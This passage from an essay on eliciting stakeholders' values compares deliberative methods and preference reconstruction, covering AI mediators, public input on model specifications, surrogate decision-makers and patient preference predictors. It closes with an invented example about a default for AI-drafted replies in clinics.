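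My main doubt about the graph is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by randomly giving half the participants a story in which a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story in which she moves the other way. If most people in both halves said she had become wiser, the arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

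A critic can trace each step in the graph back to actual participants, an advantage over coherent extrapolated volition, which would rely on an AI's predictions of people's wiser selves. But Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Klingefjord and both colleagues helped write, says that such structured models of value are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

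### AI mediators and summaries

Small-group discussion lets people answer one another, but it is expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and argue that language models could make larger deliberations possible by summarising comments, translating them and finding areas of agreement.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe an AI mediator they built. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a social or political question, and a language model drafted statements that the group might accept. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the top one, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and their opinions tended to converge.

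The participants argued only through the mediator. They could object to a draft but couldn't ask each other what they meant. That puts the method somewhere between voting on statements and a face-to-face discussion. Convergence also doesn't show that people found better reasons, since Ferreira and colleagues' participants moved closer together partly because they had become attached to their group. An organiser using such a mediator to write rules for AI systems would need to check whether people still accepted the rules later.

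Enríquez and colleagues also cite studies finding that summaries written by language models often underrepresent minority views, as does the models' training text. Suppose 200 people comment on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations. Most like the convenience, but ten say that a violent partner could read the history. A summary that reports broad support "with some privacy concerns" gets the balance of opinion about right but omits the objection that would matter most to the chatbot's designers.

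In Tessler and colleagues' process, participants can point out when a draft leaves out their objection. Organisers who summarise thousands of comments could similarly ask a sample of commenters whether the summary includes their point. They should report the results separately for common and uncommon opinions, because a summary could satisfy 95% of commenters and still leave out what the ten people who mentioned violent partners said.

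*Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes two online dialogues with a representative sample of Americans about how a chatbot should discuss mental health. Participants submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values the chatbot should respect. This was too many for everyone to vote on, so the researchers used a model to predict the missing votes. They combined these with the real votes and compared support by age, religion, political party and other characteristics. Predicting votes saves a lot of time, but some of the apparent agreement comes from the predictions. As with simulated individuals, these may be least accurate for small groups, so the researchers should report how many real votes each group cast.

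### Whether public input changes the models people use

OpenAI tried several forms of public input through the ten projects in its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which Ganguly and Moats (2024) summarise in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*. One tested AI-assisted discussion in small video calls, another combined online focus groups moderated by AI with in-person ones moderated by people, and a third aimed its online deliberation at underserved communities. The moral graph came out of the same programme.

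OpenAI then sought public input on its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For the August 2025 survey, OpenAI compared the views of over 1,000 people with the Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this work among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

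Of the four processes in the table, this survey is the most clearly connected to a commercial product, because the Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its deployed models to behave. But OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. People who disagreed with the Spec may also have had reasons that they would have abandoned after a discussion, or that would have persuaded others.

A change to the Spec also doesn't prove that the models behave differently. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May, so changes to the document probably affect the models to some extent. But that result came before the 2025 survey and can't show what the survey changed. To find out, researchers could ask models released before and after the revision the questions on which the public had disagreed with the Spec,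 but the newer model would also differ in many other ways. The experiment with two constitutions avoided this problem by changing only the constitution, but neither of its models was a commercial product.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that developers have not yet applied recent research on combining or preserving conflicting preferences to widely available models. Their claim is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a company can revise a rule after a survey and still train its model on a single set of scores.

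### Negotiating norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical case against relying on preferences that goes further than the complaint that raters are hurried or unrepresentative. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which Smart and colleagues summarise as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning AI systems with preference data will make them safe.

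Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can come from anything, including addiction and social pressure, and that a ranking doesn't show where they came from. Economists can try to correct for this by discarding choices made under bad conditions or asking what people would want with full information. But then someone has to decide which conditions are bad and which information counts. Edelman and colleagues conclude that people who correct preferences this way are already relying on values from outside the preferences, and should say so.

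Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. A pupil using an AI tutor may prefer to be given the answers, and her parents may prefer this too when they are tired. But pupils, parents and teachers could agree that a tutor should give hints first, explain its reasoning and not report every mistake to the school. They could agree on this for different reasons, and without sharing a ranking of everything a tutor could do. The pupil might want privacy, for example, while her teacher wants her to take risks.

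This proposal fits the evidence from Collective Constitutional AI, where people's rules for an assistant differed from their political opinions. The proposal also explains why one user's preferences shouldn't always decide what an AI does. A landlord may want an assistant to write misleading letters to his tenants, but the tenants have no reason to accept a norm that allows this.

One difficulty is that a general-purpose chatbot has more than one role. A pupil may ask it for help with an essay and then say that she is being bullied. A good tutor and a good counsellor would respond differently to what she says next, and somebody has to decide which norms apply. The people who negotiate the tutor's norms may never have considered a conversation that moves from essay help to bullying.

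Unequal bargaining power is another problem. If a school district needs an AI tutor by September and only one company can supply it, the company can insist on terms that the district would otherwise refuse. The resulting norms might be unfair even though everyone agreed to them. Rules could limit this, for instance by requiring the company to accept certain protections before the talks begin, but someone other than the negotiators would then have to justify those protections.

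A widely used system also affects more people than can take part in deliberation. The organisers could ask what absent people would have reason to accept, but this brings back idealised reconstruction. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, an analyst therefore still has to make predictions, but about the terms people could accept rather than their preferences. These terms are sometimes easier to predict. An analyst may not know how much a particular tenant values her privacy, but can be fairly confident that she wouldn't accept an assistant that helps her landlord deceive her.

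The parties also have to write down their agreement, and a model then has to interpret it. Edelman and colleagues criticise existing constitutions for relying on loosely worded text, and negotiators may be tempted to use vague words because everyone can agree to them. They would probably all support "The tutor should respect the pupil", for example. They would learn more by deciding what the tutor should do when a fourteen-year-old asks it not to tell her parents that she is failing mathematics.

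## Choosing and combining methods for a given group of stakeholders

Pupils, parents and teachers can meet to negotiate what an AI tutor should do. A patient in a coma can't negotiate, and it isn't practical to hold a meeting about each of the thousands of comments a website removes in a day. Asking five questions can narrow down the choice of method for finding out what affected people value.

| Question | Answer | Method it favours |
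|---|---|---|
| Can the people affected take part? | Yes | Asking them, alone or in a deliberation |
| | No | Reconstruction, under rules that others have deliberated about |
| Is there an error that anyone could check? | Yes | Reconstruction, or simply pointing out the error |
| | No | Deliberation |
| Do people disagree about facts or values? | Facts | Better information, then a survey |
| | Values | Deliberation |
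| Must the result count as consent? | Yes | Asking each person, or someone she has authorised |
| | No | Either method |
| How many decisions are there, and how fast? | Few and slow | Deliberation about each one |
| | Many or fast | Deliberation about the rule, reconstruction for each case |

People can often take part in some ways but not others. In *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, the bioethicist Scott Kim reports that 38% of people who could not consent to a drug trial could still appoint somebody to decide for them. An organiser who excluded everyone with dementia would never learn whom they trusted. Kim also describes a study in which five judges assessed whether 181 people could consent to a drug trial, and all five agreed about only 45% of them. If the obstacle is instead money, language or being outnumbered, the organiser should pay people, hire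 interpreters or reserve extra seats before resorting to reconstruction.

It doesn't take a citizens' jury to find out that a customer pays more than her neighbour for the same electricity. It is harder to tell whether she is making an error, because, as Dold warns in *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy*, failures of reasoning are hard to distinguish from differences in motive. She may stay with the more expensive supplier because she has never compared prices, or because the cheaper one once cut off her mother's heating. An analyst can find out by showing her the difference and making it easy to switch, and should stop calling her choice an error if she stays.

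An organiser can find out whether a dispute is about facts or values by asking people what they would want if the facts were settled. If residents are arguing about a reservoir, for example, she can ask whether they would support it if the town's wells were certain to run dry in ten years, and whether they would if the wells were certain to last fifty. If nearly everybody would support it in the first case and oppose it in the second, they disagree about the wells and need a survey by a hydrologist both sides trust. If people keep their positions in both cases, more measurements won't help. They need to hear from one another, because no record of past choices shows how much a farm should count against a secure water supply.

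The results of either method can inform a decision, but they are not a substitute for anyone's consent. An agency that wants to buy a farm still needs the farmer's agreement, whatever a citizens' jury advises or an analyst predicts. If the law lets the agency take the land without her agreement, the agency should say so rather than present the jury's verdict as her consent.

Deliberation is slow, so it suits a small number of lasting decisions. The organisers in Manchester spent nine months on the wording of the question alone. A website that removes thousands of comments a day could have a mini-public settle the rules and use software to apply them. Each year, it could show the participants a random sample of the results to see how many they would overrule. A moral graph is one way to record such a group's judgements for use in cases it never discussed.

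Sometimes the answers conflict. A doctor in an emergency may need consent but have no time to get it. She can justify acting on a prediction of what the patient would agree to, but only until the patient or someone the patient has authorised can decide. A company can't justify doing the same merely because it finds consultation slow.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

If a patient can't decide about treatment and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a *surrogate*, often a close relative, to decide for her. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard, called *substituted judgement*, amounts to idealised reconstruction by the surrogate.

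*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combines 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

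Studies disagree about whether discussion helps surrogates predict a patient's preferences. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which the median level of agreement was 71%, lists one study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them better. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher, so perhaps an interviewer brings out things that families don't discuss alone. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, an article about older adults and their partners, discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, it may make relatives more confident without making them more accurate.

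Surrogates can also score well without knowing much about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed that every patient wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

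### Predicting patients' choices from data

A simple rule can match relatives in other situations too. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) used American survey data to write a rule that uses only the patient's prognosis. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates 78.4%, in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average because they involved familiar situations such as comas and resuscitation. Many scenarios gave no figures, so the researchers had to treat words such as "unlikely" as a sign that the patient would refuse.

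In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed tool, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they would survey large numbers of people about their background, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. If 80% of people who resembled the patient would refuse a ventilator, her doctor would have some reason to think that she would too.

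Critics object that such a prediction, even if correct, has nothing to do with the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on material such as the patient's emails and medical records, so that it could answer as she would. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since built a similar prototype, using somewhat different methods, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. This is close to the 68% in the 2006 review, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the prototype or a relative would do better with the same patient.

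Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's messages reveal what she wanted, her family would do better to read them, because training strips out whom she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking. If they don't reveal it, the model falls back on patterns among other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find relevant statements and show them to the family word for word, with their dates and sources. Suppose a man emailed a friend thirty years ago that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. His family could then judge whether he meant it and whether he would still say it now.

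Her dilemma leaves out evidence that is spread thinly across many messages. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators, but a hundred of her messages may show her accepting painful treatment whenever it offered a chance of getting back to work. A model might detect this pattern where a search would not. Researchers could test this with people who can still answer for themselves. They could give relatives the retrieved statements and check whether a personalised model still predicts those people's answers better than the relatives do. Until then, retrieval seems the better choice, because a family can dispute an email more easily than a model's prediction.

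Both tools would use private messages, some of which reveal things about other people. Earp and colleagues say people should ideally give permission before they lose capacity, and note that a model could run locally without sending the data elsewhere. They also concede that nobody can confirm what a patient would have wanted once she can't answer. The best available tests use hypothetical scenarios or compare predictions with what people said shortly before losing capacity.

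Relatives who make decisions for patients seem to want preference predictors to help them but not replace them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using predictors. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what she would have chosen. Many interviewees thought surrogates should determine how the decision is made. Interviewees also worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups or used to deny expensive care.

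Shalowitz and colleagues describe three possible roles for a predictor: it could inform the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or do whichever of these the patient had chosen in advance. Letting the patient choose is the easiest to defend, because the predictor's authority then comes from her. On the form where she records this choice, she could also say whether doctors may correct her survey answers for loss aversion. If she left no instructions, the predictor should only inform the surrogate. A hospital that saves money when patients refuse treatment should not control predictions about whether they would refuse it.

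### Deliberating about people who cannot consent

Society also has to decide what surrogates may agree to. Research on Alzheimer's disease needs patients who are often too impaired to consent, and Kim notes that few American states have laws explicitly covering whether relatives may consent for them. *Effect of public deliberation on attitudes toward surrogate consent for dementia research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of what older people thought of such consent after deliberating.

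Researchers recruited 503 people aged 50 or over by dialling random telephone numbers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They assigned 212 to a day of deliberation (160 attended), 141 to receive the experts' slides and notes by post, and 150 to complete surveys only. Those who attended heard one talk about Alzheimer's research and another about its ethics, questioned the experts, and held three discussions in groups of five to seven. People in all three arms of the trial completed surveys about a month before the session, around the day of the session, and about a month later.

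The surveys described four studies: a lumbar puncture study to develop a diagnostic test, a drug trial, a vaccine trial, and an early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery. People said whether society should allow families to consent to each study for patients who couldn't consent themselves. The table shows how people assigned to deliberate answered, according to slides by Kim.

| Study | Would allow it: before, after, a month later | Would definitely allow it: before, after, a month later |
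|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture | 84%, 95%, 92% | 33%, 76%, 51% |
| Drug trial | 94%, 97%, 96% | 38%, 76%, 53% |
| Vaccine trial | 65%, 79%, 79% | 19%, 51%, 34% |
| Gene transfer | 56%, 67%, 67% | 17%, 41%, 30% |

Most of the additional support remained after a month, but people were less certain than they had been at the end of the day. An official could cite the trial as evidence of broad support for the lumbar puncture, but should be more careful about claiming that three quarters of people had no doubts.

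Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the change. Average scores on a 17-question test rose about as much among people who received the slides by post (from 11.3 to 14.4) as among those assigned to deliberate (from 11.5 to 14.5). But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, found that the posted slides had no detectable effect on whether people would want to take part in such research themselves. Deliberation made people more willing in all four cases, and the effect lasted for at least a month.

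Talking to others may have helped people imagine what patients and families go through, or the speakers may have been more persuasive in person than on paper. Adding a group that heard the talks but held no discussions would have helped to separate these explanations. The participants were also unusually close to the issue, since 71% were related to or friends with someone who had dementia, compared with 43% of those who declined to take part.

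Kim and colleagues also asked how much freedom people would give a relative to override their stated wishes. Before deliberation, 57% to 71% would give some or complete freedom, depending on the study. Even among people who did not want to take part, 36% to 43% would let a relative enrol them. Deliberation either left this willingness unchanged or increased it.

This complicates the case for predictors, because a patient may care more about having her sister decide than about getting the treatment she chose on a form. But a large minority would give the person deciding for them no freedom, so doctors should ask people about this while they can still answer. The trial can support a general rule that lets families consent, but it can't show what a particular family should do. Whatever people in Ann Arbor concluded, if a patient pulls her arm away from the needle, her relatives should take that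 seriously.

### Children and future generations

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that decisions about children are ethically harder than those about most adults. A baby has made no earlier choices to guide her parents and doctors, so they have to rely mainly on her interests. As she grows up, they can ask her about more and more. Adults who had the same illness in childhood can say what they are now glad or sorry about, but those who died of it can't, so the survivors' answers may make a risky treatment look better than it was.

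We can't ask distant generations what they want, and our decisions will partly shape their values. A prediction that people in 2150 won't miss forests might come true only because we cut the forests down. A mini-public can appoint some of its members to argue for future people, but future people can't tell us whether those members represented them well. The safest approach is to assume only that future people will want things nearly every way of life requires, such as clean water, and to prefer decisions they can reverse.

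### Combining the two methods

When at least some of the people affected can take part, an organiser can use each method to check the other:

1. Collect participants' private answers, then reconstruct the wider group's preferences from data on their choices, using at least two sets of assumptions.
2. Show participants the results and explain each assumption in a sentence, such as "We assumed that people who never changed the setting want the same as people who did."
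3. Let participants contest the assumptions and deliberate about what to do. The analyst should answer questions as a witness but have no part in drafting recommendations.
4. Ask participants again with the proposal reworded, and once more after several months. Put the same questions to a comparison group that did not attend.

Participants answer before seeing the reconstruction so that they don't defer to it. The reconstruction draws on choices made by people who aren't in the room, which gives them some influence on the result. During the deliberation, participants can reject the reconstruction's view that a choice was an error. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure separately. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, retested their students after a delay. The full procedure would cost more than a deliberation alone, so it makes most sense for decisions that affect many people for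 a long time.

### An invented example

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor checks each draft, and the patient gets the reply the same day. Patients can instead have a doctor write the reply, which takes three days. The clinics have to choose which option to make the default. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In a trial, a random half of patients get AI-drafted replies by default, and 80% keep them. The other half get doctor-written replies by default, and 30% switch to AI drafts. By Goldin and Reck's method, 30% of patients consistently want AI drafts, 20% consistently want doctor-written replies, and 50% keep whichever default they get. Among the consistent choosers, 60% want AI drafts. The analyst assumes the other patients have similar preferences, so recommends AI drafts as the default.

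The clinics also hold a deliberation with 60 patients chosen by lot. In the final private vote, only 21 of them (35%) support making AI drafts the default.

As with the pension default, the two results concern different questions, because only the panel voted on a rule for everyone. So the organisers ask panel members what they would choose for their own messages, and 30 of the 60 choose AI drafts. With so few people, 50% is compatible with the analyst's 60%. At least nine members must want AI drafts for themselves but oppose them as the default. They explain that a patient should agree before software drafts a message about her cancer.

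Panel members also dispute the assumption that patients knew what they were choosing. Several had never noticed the line at the foot of each message that mentioned AI. The clinics therefore ask 2,000 other patients to choose, with no default. A random half see the old notice, and 59% of them pick AI drafts. The other half see a clear explanation at the top of the page, and 47% do. The 59% figure supports the analyst's assumption that patients who keep the default want much the same as everyone else. But the gap suggests that many patients had not understood that AI was involved.

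The original ballot describes the AI default as "AI drafts unless you object". Before the panel goes home, the organisers hold another vote that calls it "same-day replies unless you ask to wait". Support rises from 21 to 24. In a vote three months later, with the original wording, it is 23. Most of the panel therefore still opposes the default after hearing a more attractive description and having time to reconsider. If support had risen to 40 with the new wording, the clinics could not have used the panel's vote to justify either default.

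The clinics could reasonably ask every patient to choose when registering, and send doctor-written replies to those who don't answer. They need medical evidence on how dangerous a three-day wait is for somebody with an infection, because the follow-up questions don't show this. They may have to handle urgent messages differently.

### What to tell stakeholders

The clinics should publish a report that patients can use to challenge the decision. They should state in it who was absent. For example, the panel may have had no members who needed an interpreter, and the trial may have counted a daughter's choice as her father's because she writes his messages. They should also state how many people declined to take part and how many left early. Tully and colleagues report that one person withdrew from each Manchester jury after the first day, and that they did not use the reserves because the reserves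 had missed that afternoon's evidence.

The report should list each error the analyst assumed people had made, the reason for assuming it, and the result without the correction. The clinics would publish both the 59% and the 47%, and explain that they rely on the lower figure because they think many patients had missed the old notice. A patient who thinks the new explanation was alarmist could then object to that step.

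Vote totals can hide dissent. At the end of the two Manchester juries, 33 of the 34 members supported using patient records for research. But 24 of those supporters wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted to use only the records of patients who opted in, and three would have given patients no choice. If a health service announced only that 33 people had supported the plan, the six who wanted an opt-in system might feel it had misrepresented them.

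The clinics should therefore publish the minority's reasons in words that its members have approved. Some of those who voted for the AI default might say that three days is a long time to wait when you are frightened. The clinics should also state in the report that the panel advised them but that they made the decision, and tell patients how to object and when the default will be reviewed.
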